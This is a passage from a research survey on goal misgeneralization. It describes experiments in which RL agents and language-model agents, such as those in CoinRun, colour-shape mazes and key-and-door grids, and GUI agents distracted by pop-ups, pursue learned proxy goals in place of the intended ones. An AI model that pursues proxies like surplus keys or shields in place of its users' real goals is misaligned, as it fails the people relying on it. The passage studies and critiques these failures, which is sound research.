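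All of these methods need a correct reward for the levels in which the object has moved. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with displaced coins without receiving any reward. ACE compared the images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each.

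After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of the two candidate reward functions, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.42%. In the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

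## Making two features of the goal compete

Moving the coin separates a rewarded object from its usual place. Researchers can also separate two features of the object itself, such as its colour and its shape. They train an agent to reach an object with both features, then put the agent in a level where one object has the first feature and another has the second, so it has to choose between them.

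Suppose the rewarded object in training is always a yellow line. An agent that heads for anything yellow and an agent that heads for any line earn the same reward in every training level. In a level with a yellow gem and a red line, they go to different objects.

### The gem and the line

Langosco and colleagues ran this test in mazes. In training, the yellow line was in a random place in each maze, so the agent could not rely on position as it had with the cheese in the corner. In the test, the gem and the red line were also in random places. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. With that many runs, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

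*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes an earlier version of the experiment that used different shapes. An agent trained on a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star. The agent in the later experiment was therefore probably not drawn to gems as such.

The 89% figure has a weakness, however. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the game shrank each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

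An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it can see and pick at random if it can see both or neither. If the two objects disappear independently at those rates, this agent would reach the gem first in 65% of levels. Invisible lines could therefore explain part of the preference for the gem, but probably not all of it.

### Same training, different choices

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the test to remove this problem. The mazes were 5×5 squares with no dead ends, the objects had pure colours, and reaching either object ended the episode. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In a typical experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels, and tested every agent on the same 1,000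 held-out levels.

They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference. They measured ability by the average number of steps, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents chose the line. When they made it blue, the agents preferred the gem, and some became much worse at getting around the maze. A blog post about the work, also called *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes two fully capable agents from this group that differed only in their seeds but made opposite choices between the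 green line and the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation is based on how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using only the red channel or only the green one, and nothing in training favours either. On a black background, the choice of channel has these consequences:

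| Test | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

An agent that uses the green channel will go to the gem when the line is red. When the line is green, it can see both objects and may choose by shape. A tester who tried only one colour of line could conclude that this agent follows colour or that it follows shape, depending on which colour they picked.

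The original mazes had textured backgrounds with colour spread unevenly across the three channels. The researchers suspected this was why the red line had not divided the agents as the green one had. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, about as many preferred one as the other, though many had no strong preference.

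An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel on a black background, and expected them to generalise correctly. Instead, those agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

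Out of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher who trains 100 agents has about an 18% chance of seeing one.

### Brown and Young's 298 agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to many more objects and asked how the order of training affects what an agent pursues. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8×8 mazes, which they saw as 128×128-pixel images. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The goal could be a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible objects.

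The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. In a second stage, they trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. They left out blue in this stage because they expected the same results as for red. Another 190 agents had an unrewarded distractor in the maze during at least part of their training, bringing the total to 298.

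For the tests, Brown and Young added a fourth colour and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes across all agents. The researchers recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarised an agent's choices by giving every object a score V, using the same formula as the Elo ratings in chess:

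P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A has a score of 150 and B has a score of −50, the difference is 200 and the agent should choose A with a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%. If C has a score of −150, the agent should choose B over C 64% of the time. The scores of A and C then differ by 300, so the agent must choose A over C 85% of the time to fit the formula. No set of scores could describe an agent with circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

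To test the scores, Brown and Young fitted them to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. This is surprising because the agents had never trained with two rewarded objects in the same maze, so nothing in their training required a consistent ranking.

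The researchers then averaged the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape to see what the agents had learned from each stage. These are their main findings for agents trained without distractors:

- Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.
- Preferences from the first stage survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.
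- A feature shared by both goals became stronger and left less room for new ones. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent cared more about red and much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.
- Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference if they did not.

### Predicting choices from the training history

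Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences without testing the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, uses ten numbers to describe an agent, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of the 4.8 million parameters in its network. An object's value, v, is a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights let some features count more than others and let training on one feature affect another.

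The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers in small steps. At each step it calculates the probability of reaching the goal, p = e^v/(1 + e^v), and changes the numbers in the direction that increases

p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The second term is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from rising to 1. Increasing v stops helping once v reaches 1/τ. The fitted value of τ was 0.698, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81% of the time. A second stage of training starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

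A simplified example shows why earlier training matters. Suppose all features have equal weight, their values start at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. The red cross starts the second stage with a value of 1 because it is red. Its value has to rise by only 1 more, and red and cross share that increase equally. Nothing in the second stage reduces the value of diamonds. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the method predicts that this agent would reach the diamond first 51% of the time and the cross first 31% of the time, even though it trained on a cross more recently.

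Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal that appears with the first. Brown and Young based their method partly on models of this kind of learning.

They fitted 57 settings, shared by all 298 agents, and compared the method with simpler methods. The mismatch in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much predicted probabilities differ from observed ones, and lower is better.

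| Method | Correct choice predicted | Mismatch for all agents | Mismatch for two-stage agents, after fitting to single-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 87.71% | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 87.10% | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 77.28% | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | – | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last column is the most demanding test, because the method had to predict the effects of a second stage without data from any agent that had gone through one. Using only the last stage gave much worse predictions, so what an agent learned first matters. The order of the stages matters less, since ignoring it reduced accuracy only slightly. The 87.71% falls to 79.03% when the analysis leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so some of the method's success comes from predicting when agents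 would fail to reach either one.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that the large number of similar histories partly makes up for this, which is reasonable for the averages. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that changing the random seed can reverse an agent's choice, so the examples of single agents are less reliable. All the agents also used the same kind of network, training algorithm and maze.

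### Why colour won in one study and shape in another

Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more than shape, and Brown and Young found the opposite. The two results are compatible, because Brown and Young's finding is an average over many objects and has exceptions. Their agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The strengths that they fitted to the features they used as goals show the same pattern:

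| Feature | Cross | Ring | Plus | Blue | Red | Diamond | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

A researcher who tested only red diamonds would conclude that colour matters more than shape. The original experiment tested only one combination, a yellow line, so its result could also have been an exception.

The setups also differed in ways that probably matter, including the size of the objects. In the largest of the original mazes, an object took up only two or three pixels in each direction, so the agent had little shape to recognise. Brown and Young's objects took up 16×16 pixels. But size can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line in small mazes where the shapes were clearly visible.

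The experiments also differ in how colours are encoded. Yellow uses two channels, so the yellow gem matched the training object in both, while the red line matched it in only one. Brown and Young's red and blue objects each used one channel.

Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to their use of a convolutional network, a type that earlier research had found to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, though of a different design, so the network type alone cannot explain the disagreement. Nobody has yet changed the differences between the studies one at a time to see which is responsible.

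### Measuring the strength of a preference with detours

A choice between two objects shows which one an agent prefers, but not how much it would give up to get that object. Brown and Young's scores measure how consistently an agent chooses an object across random mazes, which is not quite the same as the strength of its preference. To measure strength, a tester can make the preferred object gradually harder to reach and record when the agent switches to the other one.

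Suppose each step reduces the value of a reward by a factor of 0.9, as in the corridor with the coin. An agent that weighs value against distance will switch when

V_A × 0.9^(d_A) = V_B × 0.9^(d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the numbers of steps to the two objects. If it switches when A is seven steps farther away than B, then A is worth about 2.1 times as much to it as B. The episode should end at either object, or the agent may simply collect both. Detours also help to rule out accidental collection, as they did in the cheese mazes.

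The calculation assumes that only the number of steps matters. In their study of cheese in mazes, Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance also seemed to affect the choice. The results were mostly similar in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions. A tester should therefore lengthen the route by adding walls while leaving the object in place, and move the object in a separate edit. If the two edits give different switching points, the agent's choice depends on more than route length.

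Researchers studying animals use similar trade-offs to measure how much an animal wants something. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted the idea for language models. Their agents explored four virtual rooms containing letters. One room had letters on topics the model had said it liked, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The researchers moved the themes between rooms each session, so a preference for a particular room number could not explain the results.

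Tagliabue and Dung then added costs and rewards to see whether these would change the models' choices. Overall, the models' stated preferences correlated with their behavior, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. If a model kept choosing the same room even at the highest cost, the result would show only the minimum strength of its preference, and would also depend on how much the costs mattered to the model. Tagliabue and Dung note that their method assumes the model's choices reflect its preferences rather than a tendency to do what people would like.

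### Whether either choice is wrong

Calling the agent's choice of the gem a mistake may seem unfair, because every rewarded object in its training was both yellow and a line, so the reward didn't indicate which feature mattered. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was for reaching the coin, and that remained true after the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and say that choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. jbkjr and Langosco write that when there is no straightforward way to extend the training reward, the agent's built-in biases determine what it does.

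*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this problem. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, a training method that guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in those situations could produce an agent with either goal. Choosing levels better does not help, because an agent that optimally pursues the wrong goal has no regret on any training level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept this limit for their own methods and write that, if no available training level separates the two goals, a different approach may be necessary, such as an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

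The objection is therefore right that the gem test reveals a bias but does not by itself show that the agent made an error. The bias still matters because it predicts what the agent will do when the features no longer occur together outside training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask how a self-driving car might behave in an area where the school buses are red instead of yellow. The car's designers would want it to recognise a red school bus, even if every bus in its training was yellow. The training data did not capture that goal, and a forced choice can reveal the gap before the car meets a red bus. Since the bias can change with the random seed, the designers would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the system.

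Once designers know which feature they want, they can add training levels that separate it from the other. Commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi suggested adding objects of the same colour but different shapes to make the agent follow shape. Brown and Young's distractors can do this. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is an unrewarded red plus, the agent can no longer rely on going to any red object to get the reward. In the simplified version of their method with equal weights, each training step then raises the value of crosses more than the value of red, and lowers the value of pluses. When they fitted the full method only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors almost as well as when they fitted it to all the agents, with a mismatch of 0.154.

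## Keys without doors and other objects that no longer matter

The colour and shape tests changed the goal object itself. Many tasks also contain objects that matter only because of what they let an agent do. A key is worth fetching if it opens a door between the agent and its goal. A tester can leave the key in place, remove the door and see whether the agent still tries to get the key.

### Means and ends

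An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to a terminal one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines AI systems that learn a person's goals from that person's choices. In its opening example, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables. She may enjoy them or eat them only for her health, and the assistant sees the same choice either way. According to the paper, common methods of learning goals fail to separate means from ends, which leads to very bad outcomes in some environments.

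If a locked door always blocks the way to the goal during training, every successful run includes fetching the key. An agent that values only the goal then takes the same route as one that has also come to value keys. Their routes can differ once the door is removed.

Whether they do differ depends on how far out of the way the key is. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, as in the corridor with the coin. The goal is worth 1 and is six steps away. The key is two steps away in the wrong direction, so fetching it first makes the trip ten steps long. If the agent gives the key a value of k in its own right, the returns are:

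- going straight to the goal: 0.9⁵ = 0.59
- fetching the key first: 0.9k + 0.9⁹ = 0.9k + 0.39.

The agent should fetch the key only if k is more than about 0.23, so this level would not reveal a weaker preference. If the key were one step away, the threshold would be 0.11. If the key lay on one of two equally short routes, any positive k would decide the agent's choice.

### More keys than chests

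Langosco and colleagues tested for this kind of preference with Keys and Chests, a maze game adapted from Procgen. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening chests earns a reward.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

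Each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.999, so taking 20 extra steps to collect a key would reduce the value of a chest by only about 2%. Even a slight preference for keys could therefore explain these detours.

The top right corner of the screen shows pictures of the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. This is better evidence that keys had become a goal in themselves, because the agent already had a key and gave up a reward it could have earned. It also shows that the agent could not tell a picture of a key from a key in the maze.

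The average reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but that comparison is hard to interpret. An agent can open only as many chests as there are keys or chests, whichever is fewer, and reversing the ratio of keys to chests may change that limit.

Opening a chest earned a reward in training but picking up a key did not, whereas reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because it could make progress on that goal more often and earned more reward in levels where it collected more keys. The agent may instead have learned that keys are useful but not when they stop being useful, since no training level had spare keys. It would collect surplus keys under either explanation, so this edit can't distinguish between them.

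### Shields with no monsters left

In Monster Gridworld, a game built by Shah and colleagues, the agent makes shields useless by destroying all the monsters. The 14×14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of 1, and colliding with a monster gives a reward of −1 unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

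The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps. After that, a trained agent has often destroyed them all, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes faces a situation it hardly ever met in training.

Agents from that group kept seeking shields, collecting more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. The random agent's rate is a baseline for how many shields an agent collects by accident, much like the invisible coin test in CoinRun.

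For each episode length, the researchers left out the best and worst of ten agents and averaged the results of the other eight. The 25-step agents did not ignore apples altogether. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters.

However, an agent that has rarely seen a grid without monsters has had little chance to learn that they won't come back. Collecting shields could be a sensible precaution even if its only goals are apples and safety. A tester could check this by starting an episode with no monsters and the agent already holding ten shields, the most it can carry. If an agent that had reached this limit in training still went for more shields, precaution would not explain its behavior.

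### A question with nothing to find out

Asking a question can also be a means to an end. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, ten examples in which a computer asked the user for the values of the unknown letters in an expression such as j + o − 6, then evaluated it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The researchers then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

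Gopher generalised correctly to one and three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied with 6, it answered 8. The instructions in the prompt described a computer that gives the answer once it knows the value of every variable.

The results with one and three unknowns rule out the simple explanation that Gopher was copying a fixed pattern of two questions. Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's goal as asking the user at least once before answering. But in all ten prompt examples, a question came straight after the expression, so Gopher may have been following the format of the text rather than pursuing a goal of asking questions. The case shows that this ambiguity can arise from a handful of examples in a prompt, without any reward. It is weak evidence of how a current model would handle the same prompt.

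### GPT-OSS-20B and the useless key

Arghal and colleagues ran the test with a key and a door. Their agent was OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which moved through a grid drawn in text. Each symbol stood for a wall, an open square, the goal or the agent's position. The model chose one move at a time and had instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

The researchers showed the model the whole grid because, in early trials with parts of it hidden, both the model and the more powerful GPT-5.1 backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends.

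In grids without keys, the share of the model's moves that were on a shortest path fell from 97% in 7×7 grids to 79% in 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

The researchers then added keys to three kinds of grid. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent needed the key. The second had a key but no door. The third had two equally short paths with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared it with the same grid without the key. They collected about 100 runs for each row of the table.

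| Grid | Reached the goal | Accuracy | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

With the door removed, the agent left the key alone in 83% of runs, so it usually treated the key as a means of opening the door. An agent that always did so would never make a detour for the key when there was no door, but this one did in 17% of runs, which is too many to dismiss as a rare slip.

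Arghal and colleagues also report that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves in this grid were towards the key. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so only about one move in 50 was a mistake in the key's direction. Some mistakes would also go that way by chance. To measure the key's effect, a tester would need to know how often the agent's mistakes take it towards the same square when there is no key there.

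The grid with two paths is a more sensitive test, because picking up the key takes no extra steps. The agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. With no preference between the paths, it should do so in at most about 50%, and the difference is too large to be chance with about 100 runs. But a habit of moving in one direction first could also make it favour one path. The best check would be to count how often the agent crosses the key's square when the key is absent.

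Arghal and colleagues instead compared the squares visited in each pair of runs, one with the key and one without. On average, the squares common to both runs made up 65.6% of those visited in either. They take this as a sign that the key changed the agent's behaviour substantially. But the model's choices are partly random, so two runs in the same grid could also take different paths. Comparing pairs of runs without a key would show how much of the difference is due to the key.

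### Whether the key made the agent fail more often

The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key lowered the success rate. But if the runs are independent, this 4-percentage-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 8. A tester would need about 1,800 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small.

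Accuracy rose slightly when the key was present. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that a useless key affects the agent's route, but almost none that it makes the agent more likely to fail.

### Where the pull might come from

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always set this association aside for the goal in the prompt. This is plausible, but the agent may instead have been following the prompt, which described how keys open doors and included an emphasised reminder that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. That reminder no longer applied in this grid.

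A tester could separate these explanations with two changes to the prompt. One would delete the passage about keys and doors. The other would keep the passage but replace the word "key" and its symbol, K, with a made-up word and a different letter.

| Cause of the pull | Passage deleted | Made-up word for "key" |
|---|---|---|
| Associations from the model's training | Pull remains | Pull disappears |
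| The instructions in the prompt | Pull disappears | Pull remains |
| Any unusual symbol in the grid | Pull remains | Pull remains |

The pull could have more than one cause, in which case each change would weaken it without removing it. The amount of reasoning may also matter. The researchers used the model's low reasoning setting because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids. A model that reasoned longer might detect more often that there was no door.

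### Distractors that never had a use

A key without a door resembles something that was once useful, but other distractors never had any bearing on the task. Researchers have long added them to simulated robot tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) replaced the background with videos and varied the camera's position and the colours of objects to make perception harder. Researchers could choose how large the changes were and how fast the camera and colours changed.

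*AD3* (2024) used two kinds of distractor: a grey video of driving cars behind the simulated robot, and a second robot of similar shape moving in the background. Unlike the cars, the second robot requires the agent to work out which of two similar bodies its actions control.

A distractor can be very simple and still ruin an agent's performance. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to push an object across a table to a target position. They then changed one feature at a time and ran 100 trials of each version:

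- In the original scene, the robot succeeded in 78% of trials.
- With the object red instead of black, it succeeded in 73%.
- With the arm starting closer to the camera, it succeeded in 87%.
- With the table yellow instead of white, it never succeeded.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the table mattered so much because it takes up a large part of the image. Changing the object's colour had little effect, even though the object is what the robot has to push.

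It would be a mistake to conclude that the robot's goal was to push things across white tables. Like noise in the image of the corridor, the colour of the table has no bearing on the right action. In the earlier notation for optimal policies, if θ′ is level θ with a distractor added, then

Π\*(R, θ′) = Π\*(R, θ)

for every goal R that does not involve the distractor. The robot's failure therefore doesn't favour one such goal over another, and the likeliest explanation is that the network could no longer make sense of the image.

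Removing a door is different because it changes the best route for an agent that values only the exit, but may not change it for one that also values keys. A distractor can also reveal a preference if the agent repeatedly and competently goes to it. Testers have to record what the agent did as well as whether it succeeded, because a robot arm that moves aimlessly and one that skillfully pushes the object to the wrong place can both have a success rate of zero.

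### Irrelevant content on a screen

Language-model agents that operate computers through the screen meet distractors constantly. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such agents on 207 website and phone tasks, with and without everyday disturbances such as pop-ups, delays and misleading labels, while keeping the instructions and success criteria the same. People who tried a sample of the disturbed tasks completed all of them within the agents' ten-step limit, so the disturbances did not make those tasks impossible.

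*ENVS* (2026) describes a similar test, OSWorld-Noisy, which simulates a second, harmless user who takes notes or opens folders while the agent works. Its designers also required that no interruption make a task unsolvable.

Wu and colleagues had each agent attempt each task three times under each condition, and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. All seven agents solved fewer tasks when there were disturbances, with relative drops of 13.8% to 78.6%. Six agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8, so they differed mainly in the software that shows the screen to the model and carries out its actions.

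Two phone agents illustrate how much that software may matter. Both used GPT-5.5, and each solved 40% of the 35 phone tasks under normal conditions. With disturbances, one solved nine tasks (25.7%) and the other solved three (8.6%). Part of this gap could be chance because there were so few tasks, but the website agents that shared GPT-5.5 also differed widely. When agents have the same model and instructions, a difference between them is more likely to come from how they read and operate the screen than from what they are pursuing.

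Some of these disturbances, such as a delay or an incoming call, can do more than distract the agent, because they can change what it needs to do next. Timing disturbances caused the largest average fall, 35.3%, and purely visual ones caused the smallest, 16.0%.

A fake search bar was the disturbance most like a key without a door, because it looks useful but isn't. For tasks the agent completed both with and without a disturbance, Wu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run into the other. Divided by the length of the undisturbed run, this count was 1.40 for the fake search bar, 0.24 for a shadow and 0.81 on average. Agents rarely repeat a task exactly, so some of the difference between runs would occur without any disturbance.

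In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how pop-ups and other additions to the screen affect an older and much smaller screen-using model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Its success rate on desktop tasks fell from 24.21% to 10.28% when pop-ups appeared, but only to 23.31% with stray marks on the screen and 22.75% with subtitles. The agent sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when it did not cover the button the agent needed.

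Sun and colleagues attribute these clicks to poor grounding, meaning that the agent has trouble finding the right place on the screen. But agents usually close a pop-up to reach something behind it, and an agent could have learned to close pop-ups even when they aren't in the way. The position of the clicks would help distinguish these explanations. Clicks on the pop-up's close button would suggest a habit, while clicks scattered around the intended button would suggest poor grounding.

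Poor perception does not seem to explain every such failure. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier study, *Caution for the Environment*, in which unrelated pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chat messages misled both general-purpose and specialised models. Better perception alone did not consistently help. *MIRAGE-Bench* also notes that agents tend to be more robust when they receive both the screenshot and an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the items on the screen.

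A tester can run the same task with and without the accessibility tree, which gives the agent a text label for every item. If the agent stops clicking on the pop-up when it has the labels, it had probably misread the screen. If it keeps clicking, misreading is a less likely explanation, and the tester has more reason to ask whether the agent has learned to treat closing pop-ups as part of the task.

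## Rearranging the layout and simplifying the task

An agent that understands its task should do as well with a distractor as without one. Many layout changes shouldn't affect its performance either. Turning a maze on its side, for example, doesn't change the length of the route through it. Other edits make the task easier, so a competent agent should do at least as well as it did in training. If its score falls after one of these edits, the difficulty of the task can't explain the drop.

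### Four ways to rearrange a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the key-and-door experiment, on four transformations of its text grids. They reflected the grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start with the goal, or transposed the grid, which turns its rows into columns. The table shows each transformation of a 3×3 grid. A is the agent, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is an open square.

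| Version | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A . . | # # . | . G . | right, right, down, down, left |
| Reflected left to right | . . A | . # # | . G . | left, left, down, down, right |
| Rotated clockwise | . # A | G # . | . . . | down, down, left, left, up |
| Start and goal swapped | G . . | # # . | . A . | right, up, up, left, left |
| Transposed | A # . | . # G | . . . | down, down, right, right, up |

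Every route takes five steps. Reflection, rotation and transposition keep neighbouring squares next to each other and keep walls as walls, so each route through the old grid has a matching route of the same length through the new one. Swapping the start and goal also preserves the route length, because the agent can retrace its steps. In a grid with a locked door, the swap could make the task impossible, because an agent that started behind the door might be unable to reach the key.

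Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's performance on 300 grids with its performance on transformed versions of them. The grids covered 30 combinations of size and wall density, with ten grids for each. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether increases or decreases dominate. No transformation significantly changed the agent's success rate or the share of its moves that were optimal. The p-values ranged from 0.179 to 0.949, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the largest effect size was small, at 0.109.

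This makes it unlikely that any of the transformations consistently helps or hurts the agent by a large amount, but it does not show that they have no effect. To show that, a tester would decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes differences that large.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. The model reads a grid row by row, so two squares side by side are close together in the text, while a square and the one below it are a whole row apart. If this makes vertical moves harder for the model, transposing a grid with a mostly vertical route would help the agent, and transposing one with a mostly horizontal route would hurt it. If the generator produces both kinds equally often, the test will show no overall difference, however strong the effect is. A better test would ignore the direction of each change and check whether the agent's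 results differ more between a grid and its transformed version than between two sets of runs on the same grid.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour depends on information relevant to the task, not on incidental features of particular grids. That may be right, but their accuracy measure counts any move on a shortest route as correct, so it would not detect a habit of going left whenever two routes are equally short.

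A transformation can distinguish between two explanations of an agent's behaviour only if one of them depends on a fixed direction or place. Reflecting a CoinRun level would put the coin on the left, so an agent that just moves right would miss it. But an agent that heads for the end wall would still reach the coin, because the wall moves with the coin.

### Editing the memory of Atari games

An agent may fail in a new layout because the layout is harder in some way that nobody noticed. Simplifying the task rules out this explanation, provided the new version really is easier.

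*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents simplified and otherwise altered versions of games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used collection of Atari 2600 games. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers find the cell in the console's memory that controls a feature and overwrite it when the game starts or at every step.

In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 in all of them turns every car black. Some features are harder to change. Pong keeps the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game immediately overwrites any change to cell 50, so the researchers have to change cell 21.

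Three of their edits show the range:

- In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball all the time. In the edited game, it stands still after returning the ball and moves again only when the agent has hit the ball back.
- In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. The edit stops all the cars and moves some of them to set positions.
- In Space Invaders, the edit moves the player's protective shields 1 or 3 pixels to the right, which people often don't notice.

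Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games without retraining them. Six kinds of agent learned directly from the screen. DQN, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN estimate how much future reward each action will bring, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game.

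The table shows scores for five of these agents and for people who played the same versions. C51 is missing because no trained agent was available for Space Invaders. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

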